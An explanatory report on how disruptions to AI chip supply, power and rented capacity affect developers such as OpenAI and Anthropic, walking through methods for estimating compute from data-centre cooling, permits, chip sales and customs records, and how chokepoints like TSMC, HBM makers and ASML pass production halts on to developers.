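# How Disruptions to AI Compute Supply Affect a Developer's Ability to Train and Run Models

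## What compute supply is and how it can be disrupted

Compute is the capacity of AI chips to do calculations, or the amount of calculation they have done. Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use it to test ideas, train models and run the finished models for customers. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the industry, and much of what outsiders know about who has how many chips comes from its estimates.

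These chips come from a small number of factories, and running them takes buildings and a great deal of electricity. Export controls, shortages, accidents, grid limits and war can all disrupt the supply of compute. Developers have staked a lot on continued supply. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points to hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment and lists energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

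### From chip design to a working data centre

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. None of the three fabricates its processors. For the most advanced ones, they rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory made of stacked chips and comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a common base so that data can move between them quickly. Fabrication, memory and packaging are all chokepoints, meaning steps with few suppliers and no quick substitute.

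Server makers then build the packaged chips into machines, typically eight H100s to a server or 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200s to a rack. The servers go into a data centre with power, cooling and network connections. The largest data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Installing chips in a finished building takes much less time. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported about three months between delivery and first income, and by the end of that year it reported only weeks.

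The last link in the supply chain is the developer, which often does not own the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips belonging to their parent companies, which also need them for advertising, recommendations and (in Google's case) outside customers. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, runs its own data centres and has begun to rent part of them to Anthropic and Google.

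### Stock, flow and the units of measurement

A developer's chip stock is what it has installed, and its chip flow is what it adds in each period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, so its flow over 2025 was about 1.36 million. If OpenAI had added no chips that year, it would have ended 2025 with less than a quarter of the compute it actually had. A year without new equipment would have little effect on a steel company.

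These figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. The unit measures only peak speed. Nvidia's H800, for instance, counts as one H100e because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but it does less useful work in a large training run because its connections to other chips are slower.

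IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Based on the wattages in Epoch AI's documentation, one megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s with a combined capacity of about 1,210 H100e. The 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's public database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total facility power, which includes the overheads. Confusing the two can make a compute estimate badly wrong. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 without specifying which it meant. If it meant facility power, the estimate of its compute falls from 1.74 million H100e to just over 1 million. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance.

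Utilisation can mean the share of a chip's peak performance that goes into useful calculation while a job is running. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for the main phase of training on H800s, measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, which is half its 8-bit peak. At those rates, 10,000 H800s produce between 3.8 and 9.0 septillion (10²⁴) operations in a 30-day month. Utilisation can also mean the share of time that a fleet is doing useful work. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, but power draw is only a rough guide to how busy the chips are.

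### What developers use compute for

Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a developer runs many smaller-scale experiments, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases. The compute used for experiments and training is called research compute. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, comes after training and continues for as long as the model is in use.

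The newest published breakdown of compute spending comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 at least 66% of the company's compute spending went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. The rest went to free access to its Claude models. The latest figures for OpenAI are from 2025, when Epoch AI finds a roughly even split. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's analysis of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter.

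| Developer and period | Compute spending | Training and research | Serving users | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $6.8 billion | about 74% | about 26% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16.3 billion | roughly half | roughly half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at least 51%, with internal use | at most 44% paying, 5% free | Tom's Hardware |
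| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 66%, with internal use | at most 27% paying, 7% free | Tom's Hardware |

The two companies moved in opposite directions, so there is no standard split to use in an estimate. Anthropic's research share is also somewhat inflated, because "internal use" includes its staff running Claude, which is inference. These shares also measure spending rather than hardware. Anthropic's bill covers cloud fees, data-centre rents, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Prices vary a lot between contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity that cost significantly more than its capacity under multi-year agreements, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). A workload on expensive short-term chips therefore takes up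 a bigger share of the bill than of the hardware.

Anthropic's split does not separate experiments from final training runs, and the evidence that does is older. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. They found 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, over periods between mid-2024 and September 2025. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably made up a larger share of actual computation than of spending. The compute used in a final run is also a poor guide to the total used in development. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more in total development.

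A final training run needs a large block of chips at the same time, which an annual average of compute use does not show. A developer that lost most of its chips might therefore be unable to finish its next model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months in 2024. OpenAI's whole fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100 equivalents over that year, which suggests it had around 200,000 in the middle of the year. This single run may therefore have used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's fleet while it lasted.

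### Four kinds of disruption

New chips can stop arriving because a government bans their sale (as the United States has done with advanced chips for China), memory runs short or a factory halts. The developer keeps the chips it has but loses the growth it was counting on, and that loss increases each month. The effect is delayed because chips already sold take time to install. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were operating, depending on how long installation takes. If sales had stopped then, data centres would have continued to fill up for another three to six months.

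Installed chips can stop working because of a power failure, a cooling fault, a fire or an attack, such as those that damaged data centres in the Gulf in 2026. The stock of working chips falls at once, but deliveries may continue as before, and a fast-growing developer can use them to make up much of the loss. OpenAI added an average of about 113,000 H100e a month in 2025, so at that rate it could have replaced a permanent loss of 100,000 in less than a month, provided it had somewhere to put the replacements. The severity of the disruption also depends heavily on whether the chips are destroyed or only without power.

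Delays to power or buildings are harder to see from outside, because chip sales can stay high while the delivered chips sit in storage and less new compute comes online. A six-month delay across all new sites would leave a developer that quadruples its compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, with half the compute it had planned. Once a building opens, the stored chips can be installed quickly, whereas replacing chips that were never made means waiting for factory capacity. Contracts already allow for such delays. Either side can end $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda, worth about $41.3 billion in total, if Lambda fails to secure its facility lease in time.

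Finally, a supplier can withdraw access to rented capacity. This reduces the developer's stock of compute but not the world's, since the same chips go on working for somebody else. If the capacity had not yet been delivered, the developer loses future flow instead. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI under a contract that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery, the contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent per month on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic pays a large premium for this capacity, so the contract probably provides a smaller share of Anthropic's chips than of its compute spending, but that is still a large part of the fleet to hold on 90 days' notice. Longer contracts offer more security, but Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures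 to figure out Anthropic's business* points out that Anthropic must pay for its non-cancellable capacity whether it uses it or not.

### Who needs the estimates

An export-control official wants to know how much a rule reduces the number of chips entering a country over several years. Measuring this national flow also requires counting domestic production and chips rented abroad. A developer planning for outages knows exactly which chips it has and has little use for H100-equivalents. It needs to know which jobs stop in the first hour, which of them can move elsewhere, and when the lost capacity comes back.

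Deterrence analysts, who ask whether the threat of sabotage could restrain a rival's AI programme, want to know how many months the rival would fall behind and how soon it could rebuild. The percentage of chips lost is not much use to them by itself.

People drafting an agreement to limit AI would find it hard to decide what to count. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips but owned almost none of it, so a limit on ownership would have applied to its cloud suppliers. A limit on final training runs would have left out about nine-tenths of OpenAI's 2024 research spending.

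### The chain of calculation

All of these estimates draw on the same sequence of quantities, though few users need every one of them.

1. **Capacity held.** This is the stock in H100e that the developer can actually use, plus the flow it expects. Outsiders know it only roughly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, so a loss of a tenth would be smaller than the uncertainty about the total.
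2. **Capacity lost.** A disruption removes part of the stock, part of the flow or both, from a given date.
3. **Substitution.** The developer makes up some of the loss with other chips, sites, suppliers or methods. Working compute at any moment is the capacity it would have held, minus what is still missing, plus what it has substituted.
4. **Recovery.** Recovery time runs from the loss until a stated share of the former capacity works again. The share has to be stated, because the last tenth may take far longer than the first half.
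5. **Effect on training and inference.** The gap between planned and working compute, added up over time, gives the calculation that did not happen. Losing 100,000 H100e for three months and losing 300,000 for one month come to the same total, yet the larger loss may halt a training run that the smaller one would have spared. The result also depends on whether the developer cuts experiments, final runs or service to customers.
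6. **Lag.** This is the number of months by which the developer trails where it would otherwise have been. Analysts usually reckon it in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Researchers can go on improving algorithms with fewer chips, though probably more slowly, so the lag in a developer's models need not equal the length of the outage.

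## Estimating a developer's capacity from infrastructure data

To estimate how a disruption affects a developer, an analyst first needs to know how much compute the developer had before it. Developers rarely publish this. OpenAI is the only leading developer that Epoch AI knows of to have disclosed its total for several years running, and it gave the figure in gigawatts. Outsiders estimate the rest either from the bottom up, by finding data centres, judging how much equipment each one can cool, and inferring the chips inside, or from the top down, by counting the chips that manufacturers have sold and dividing them among the buyers. Epoch AI uses both methods and publishes its formulas.

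### From a building to a number of chips

Epoch AI counts a group of nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) as one AI data centre if they run specialised AI chips and share a hardware owner or an operator. Its researchers learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and sometimes find one while researching another. From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse except for the machinery outside, mainly rows of cooling units and backup generators.

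Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof went up. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Recent images of that quality cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Researchers also use air-quality permits, which operators normally need because diesel generators pollute. The permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but researchers check it against other evidence.

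Company announcements also need checking. The Federation of American Scientists compared a Gulf data-centre company's press releases with images of its site. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. The company had originally promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April announcement it postponed the first phase to December 2026.

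The central step is to estimate power from cooling. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be sized to match. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. Two formulas follow:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

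Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting add to that of the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the ratio of a facility's average energy use to that of its computing equipment, and peak PUE is the same ratio for power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information about a site. It gives no general default for the cooling overhead, but the overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE because total cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power.

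A hypothetical site has 100 identical chillers, each able to remove 2.2 MW of heat. Together they can remove 220 MW, which supports 200 MW of IT power at an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1. Total facility power is 240 MW if a large cloud company runs the site and 280 MW if another operator does.

The next formula turns power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

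Chip power is the rated draw of one chip. The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it uses a combined figure of 1.74 for the two overheads, taken from Nvidia's GB200 rack. A 1,000-watt chip with that combined overhead needs 1,740 watts of IT power, so the hypothetical site holds about 115,000 of them.

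The last step converts chips to H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the figure on the data sheet. Most training does not use sparsity, so Epoch AI halves the advertised number. If the data sheet for the invented chip gives 8,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity, the usable peak is 4,000 trillion, or 2.02 H100e, and the site's capacity is about 232,000 H100e.

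The capacity estimate would be very different if the same building held different chips. The figures below for real chips use the wattages and speeds in Epoch AI's documentation.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Chips in 200 MW | Capacity of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 138,000 | about 138,000 H100e |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 230,000 | about 151,000 H100e |
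| Invented 1,000-watt chip | 1,740 W | 2.02 | about 115,000 | about 232,000 H100e |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 96,000 | about 242,000 H100e |

Outsiders usually don't know which chips a site uses, so Epoch AI guesses from the owner and the opening date, assuming that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7. Where the company has disclosed the number and type of chips, Epoch AI can instead calculate IT power from the chips, multiplying their number by server power per chip and by 1.14. It trusts this method more than the cooling model and uses it as a check.

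### How far off a site estimate can be

Epoch AI has a true figure to check its estimates of cooling capacity against in only two cases, and both estimates were very close. At a Google data centre, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

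At other sites, Epoch AI can only compare the cooling model with another estimate, such as one from a chip count. The model's results there fall between 77% and 118% of the reference value. That range somewhat understates the model's error, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, and the largest error was bigger before the tuning. Another Epoch AI analysis suggests that 80% of its IT-power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is the safer figure to use for a site nobody has checked. For the invented site, that gives an 80% range of 143 to 280 MW, or about 166,000 to 325,000 H100e if the guess about the chip is right.

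The largest published mistake came from misidentifying the type of cooling. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft building that turned out to use air-cooled condensers, and got 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size. That made the error easy to catch, but a misidentification that inflated the estimate by half would look plausible and could stay in the database for a long time. The method doesn't work at all for some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. This matters most for Anthropic, because Trainium2 probably accounted for about half of its power at the end of 2025.

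Other evidence can narrow the range. For one campus that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six sources for total facility power, including company reports and both of its own models. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Adding up many sites also reduces the percentage error, but by less than it would if the sites' errors were independent. With independent errors, the total for ten equal sites would be within about 11% of the truth four times out of five. But all ten estimates use the same cooling model and the same overheads, so they share some errors. If the 1.74 figure is too low, the estimate for every site that depends on it will be too high.

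### Counting from the sales side

The top-down method estimates capacity from chip sales rather than from individual buildings. For Nvidia and AMD, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) takes each quarter's AI chip revenue, splits it among the chip models on sale, and divides each part by an estimated price to get the number of chips sold. It then simulates many combinations of the uncertain inputs to get a range.

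Estimates of how many chips Nvidia has sold depend heavily on the assumed price. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold 4 million chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But a breakdown of Nvidia's accounts by You and colleagues gives about $126 billion of Hopper revenue, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. The second estimate is much closer to Huang's count but assumes a higher price than his. He may have rounded both numbers, and some of the revenue came from complete servers, which cost more than the chips in them.

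Google does not sell its TPUs the way Nvidia sells its chips, so TPU volumes are estimated from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, roughly 65% of it from custom processors. You et al. attribute about $12 billion to Google. They estimate the price of each chip by adding up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly and assuming a gross margin of about 60% for Broadcom, which gives roughly $4,100 for a v6e and $12,000 for a v7. At those prices, $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e chips or 1 million v7 chips, so the estimate depends heavily on the mix of versions, which they judge largely from conversations with experts and analysts. Total computing power varies less with the mix than the number of chips does, because the v7 is much faster.

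Customs records give national totals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines them with domestic production and finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The customs codes that cover AI chips also include ordinary processors and PCs, as World Trade Atlas points out, and the recorded values reflect prices as well as quantities. The records are least reliable where trade restrictions give people a reason to hide shipments. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Counts of chips that enter China also leave out computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the known capacity of Chinese data centres as a lower bound.

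Epoch AI uses sellers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases to estimate who owns the chips that have been sold. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Analysts can roughly check such estimates against company accounts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the hypothetical 200 MW site would cost about $7.6 billion, including $5.2 billion for servers and networking. An owner whose reported investment was far below that could not have paid for the site outright, though it might have borrowed or leased.

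Sales figures overstate working compute because chips take time to install. Epoch AI usually assumes a delay of three months, and its estimates for developers allow for about six weeks to six months. The assumed delay greatly affects the estimate when sales are growing fast. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 3.4 million were running.

There is little direct evidence on the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. The delay was unusually long in at least one case, in early 2025, when overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months after the servers had arrived. Using a typical delay also ignores variation between chips. In an example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest go to work immediately. If cumulative sales triple over that year, 56% of all the chips ever sold are running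 at the end of it, but an analyst who applied a one-year delay to every chip would estimate 33%.

### How the two methods check each other

The compute at all known sites cannot exceed the compute chipmakers have sold. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of the world's AI compute that a site database covers. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a database of 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database had 86 sites and an estimated 44%. In December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so the compute it has not located could be 21% to 70% of the total.

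The database favours large data centres and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. Sites under 100 MW could together add up to a significant amount of capacity. A developer that rents space in many older halls will therefore be harder to see in the data than one with a single new campus, even if both have the same compute.

Checking Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership against its estimates for individual buildings is a weaker test than it looks, because the two share data. Epoch uses its ownership figures to guess which chips are in a building, and it uses buildings to estimate what SpaceXAI owns and part of what Amazon owns. Epoch says it relies only on the independent parts to avoid circular reasoning. For Amazon's Trainium2, though, the sales estimate itself came mainly from two campuses.

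Amazon has since given a figure that can be compared with the estimate by You and colleagues. They expected the two campuses built for Anthropic to hold 1.3 million Trainium2 chips around the start of 2026. They judged this to be about half of all those deployed and arrived at a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon's figure for early 2026, which Epoch AI cites in its later work, is 1.4 million. The central estimate was almost 80% too high, and even the bottom of the range was more than 40% too high. Part of the error was probably in the site counts, since Epoch AI now puts the larger campus at about 700,000 chips at the end of 2025, where the earlier work had expected a million. The larger error was in assuming that the two campuses held only half of the total. Morgan Stanley had used the chips' share of packaging capacity to forecast production of 1.1 to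 1.4 million in 2025. That forecast seemed too low to You and colleagues, but it now looks closer than their own estimate.

### Who is using the chips

Neither method can identify the user of a rented chip. Cloud companies often keep their tenants secret, and a shared building looks the same from outside whoever rents the chips in it. I expect satellite images to be useless here. For most developers, Epoch AI does not start its estimates from data center sites.

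 The estimates for the end of 2025 rest on very different evidence, and the width of the intervals reflects it.

| Developer | Estimate, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 H100e | 587,000 to 787,000 | 1.3 | company statements about its own sites |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.7 | its own disclosure of power capacity |
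| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.0 | a competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 | an assumed share of Google's chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.7 | an assumed share of Meta's chips |

For OpenAI, Epoch AI converts the disclosed gigawatts into chips by assuming that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling, shifted by the installation delay. It also estimates capacity by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the going price of a chip-hour. For the end of 2025, the two estimates are close, at 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from spending. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is about 506,000, nearly a third higher than the power estimate. Epoch AI prefers the power estimates because calculating a year-end chip count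 from a year's spending requires more assumptions.

Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. The 1.4 GW figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how its competitor looked. That figure would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. If its fleet had also been 42% the size of OpenAI's, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, which is below the lower bound of Epoch AI's interval.

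The discrepancy could have an innocent explanation, such as cheaper chips or growth that came mostly late in the year. Anthropic's listing documents support the second explanation. They report $2.33 billion in compute spending for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $4.5 billion of the reported $6.8 billion for the second half, if both figures cover the same costs. Site data also offer some support for the capacity estimate, since the two Amazon campuses probably gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e, roughly half of the estimated total. The estimate of the other half depends on the memo and on what Anthropic is known to rent elsewhere.

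Estimating Google DeepMind's capacity requires separating its share of compute from the rest of Google's. Google has said that around half of its AI compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used about 35% of that half and that DeepMind used about 57% of the other half. Under these assumptions, DeepMind's share of Google's working chips is 46%, with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%. Epoch AI says the DeepMind shares involve "significant guesswork". Its estimate for Meta relies on a similar split between AI research and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

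Estimates of a developer's capacity also depend on whether they include the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. This choice can change a developer's total by 10 to 25%. In a disruption, who controls this compute matters more than how it is counted, because the developer may be unable to move it to research when its own chips fail.

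A data centre can also change tenants suddenly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one SpaceX data centre, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of another. The first site was equal to 44% of SpaceXAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 and nearly a quarter of Anthropic's. The buildings, chips and owner stayed the same, so the change was visible only in the companies' announcements and accounts.

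### Installed capacity and capacity in use

All these figures describe what the chips could do at full speed. Epoch AI states that it does not model how much of a developer's capacity is in use. A building may have all its cooling in place before its racks are full, and a rented chip may sit idle between jobs.

Even a busy chip runs far below its peak rate. At peak, the invented site's 232,000 H100e could perform about 1,190 septillion 8-bit operations in a 30-day month. At the rates that Denain and Wu assumed for training on H800s, it would perform between 90 and 210 septillion. The capacity estimate is therefore a poor measure of the work an outage interrupts, though it is useful for comparing developers who use their chips about equally well.

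H100e also measures capacity for some kinds of work better than for others. Serving a model, for instance, depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a newer index that takes both into account. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Losing 100,000 H100e of new chips could therefore hurt a developer's customers much more than losing 100,000 H100e of old ones.

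### What public data can show after a disruption

If the invented site lost power for two weeks, its working capacity would be zero, but every formula above would still give 232,000 H100e because its chillers, permits and chips would be unchanged. The Federation of American Scientists finds that ordinary satellite images are much better at tracking construction than activity, since they cannot show the chips or how fast the fans are turning. Thermal images might help, but the Federation leaves testing them to future research. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

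Lasting physical changes are easier to see. Images can show that a building has burned down, that construction has stopped or that rebuilding has begun, although clouds can hide a site and recent images are harder to get than old ones. Images also give a better estimate of proportional loss than of absolute loss. If one of four identical buildings is gone, the site has lost a quarter of its capacity, even if the estimate for the whole site is wrong by a factor of 1.4. Converting that quarter into H100e reintroduces the error, which then affects any forecast based on the result. If several developers share the site, the image also doesn't show which of them lost the chips.

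A disruption to chip deliveries would affect sellers' quarterly accounts, but reported sales might not fall. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter. At that growth rate, a disruption that removed a fifth of expected deliveries would leave sales roughly flat from one quarter to the next, and analysts would have to compare sales with a forecast to see the loss. Price increases could hide even more of the loss. If a shortage raised chip prices by 25% and revenue held steady, the number of chips sold would have fallen by 20%, but analysts who still divided revenue by the old price would miss the drop.

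To measure a short outage, an outsider would need the operator or its customers to disclose how much capacity had stopped working and for how long. SpaceX has reported a "nameplate" capacity of 1.0 GW for the end of March 2026, but that figure wouldn't show an outage, because nameplate capacity is what a company has installed and doesn't change when the power goes off.

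## How interruptions in chip production reach developers

A halt in chip production takes months to reach a developer, because chips made before the halt are still on their way to data centres. The length of the delay depends on which step stops and how many chips and parts have already passed it. Advanced fabrication, packaging, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that print the circuits each depend on at most three companies, so a disruption at one company can delay a large share of the world's AI chips.

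### Where production depends on a few companies

TSMC does nearly all of the leading-edge fabrication and packaging for AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). An advanced wafer spends about three months in the plant, by a common rule of thumb, so TSMC always has roughly three months' output in progress. If a plant runs out of something it needs only for the early stages, it can still finish the wafers that have passed them. But a full shutdown halts those wafers too, and TSMC may have to scrap some.

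Samsung and Intel also run advanced plants, and Nvidia's annual report lists Samsung and TSMC among the companies that make its chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). But a design made for one company's process needs a lot of rework before another company can produce it. Getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, according to *TSMC Risk*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery. TSMC's own plant in Arizona is a closer substitute, but in January 2026 its chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, so it offered no protection against a halt in packaging there.

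TSMC's CoWoS is the main packaging method for AI chips, though Intel sells a rival. If packaging stops, fabricated processors pile up and developers get no new chips. Packaging lines can keep running after fabrication stops, until they run out of processors or memory to join. TSMC told investors in October 2026 that it would make sure it had enough CoWoS capacity for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

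Three companies make HBM. If one halts production, the other two can make up for the lost output only if they have spare capacity, and in 2026 they had very little. HBM also takes longer to make than ordinary memory because the maker has to stack and connect the chips after fabricating them. The stacks are made of DRAM, the type of memory found in phones and PCs, so manufacturers can slowly shift some production between the two.

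The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A halt in its deliveries would take the longest to affect developers. TSMC could keep making chips with its existing machines, but its new plants would open late, and developers would see slower growth in chip supply a year or more afterwards. Losing ASML's engineers would have a faster effect, because they work alongside TSMC's staff in the plants. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), TSMC doesn't plan to adopt ASML's next generation of machines until 2030, so a delay to those machines would have little effect on its output this decade.

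Stocks of finished chips are usually small. During the pandemic shortage, American companies that used chips held about five days' supply, according to the US commerce secretary of the time, cited in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*. AI chips are too expensive to stockpile deliberately, but those still waiting to be installed provide a larger, unintended buffer. Epoch AI estimates that they made up 20 to 40% of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

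### Why a missing input need not stop the chips

At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and shipping mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The stoppage disrupted about a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and cut off about a third of its helium. Taiwan and South Korea get 30 to 40% of their electricity from gas, which they have to import by sea, and chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas. In April, Epoch AI judged the risk to Asian chip plants to be low even if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

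The argument rests on energy being a small share of a chip's price. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price of around 11 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that cost roughly $3 billion. Epoch AI puts this at under 3% of TSMC's revenue, but revenue that year was about $90 billion, so the share was a little over 3%, a difference that doesn't affect the argument. Both TSMC and SK Hynix keep more than half of their revenue as operating profit. Electricity would have to cost more than fifteen times as much to use up that margin, whereas gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%.

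Nvidia can absorb an even larger rise in electricity prices. In Epoch AI's simplified example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If about 3% of that $10,000 ($300) goes to electricity, a tenfold rise in electricity prices would add $2,700 per chip, less than 7% of what the customer pays.

A high margin also lets chipmakers outbid other users when there isn't enough to go round. One estimate that Epoch AI cites puts the semiconductor industry's share of world helium use at 24%. With a third of the supply gone, the remaining two-thirds is still almost three times what all chipmakers normally use. More generally, if chipmakers need a share *s* of the normal supply and a disruption removes a share *L*, they can still buy all they need as long as:

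s ≤ 1 − L

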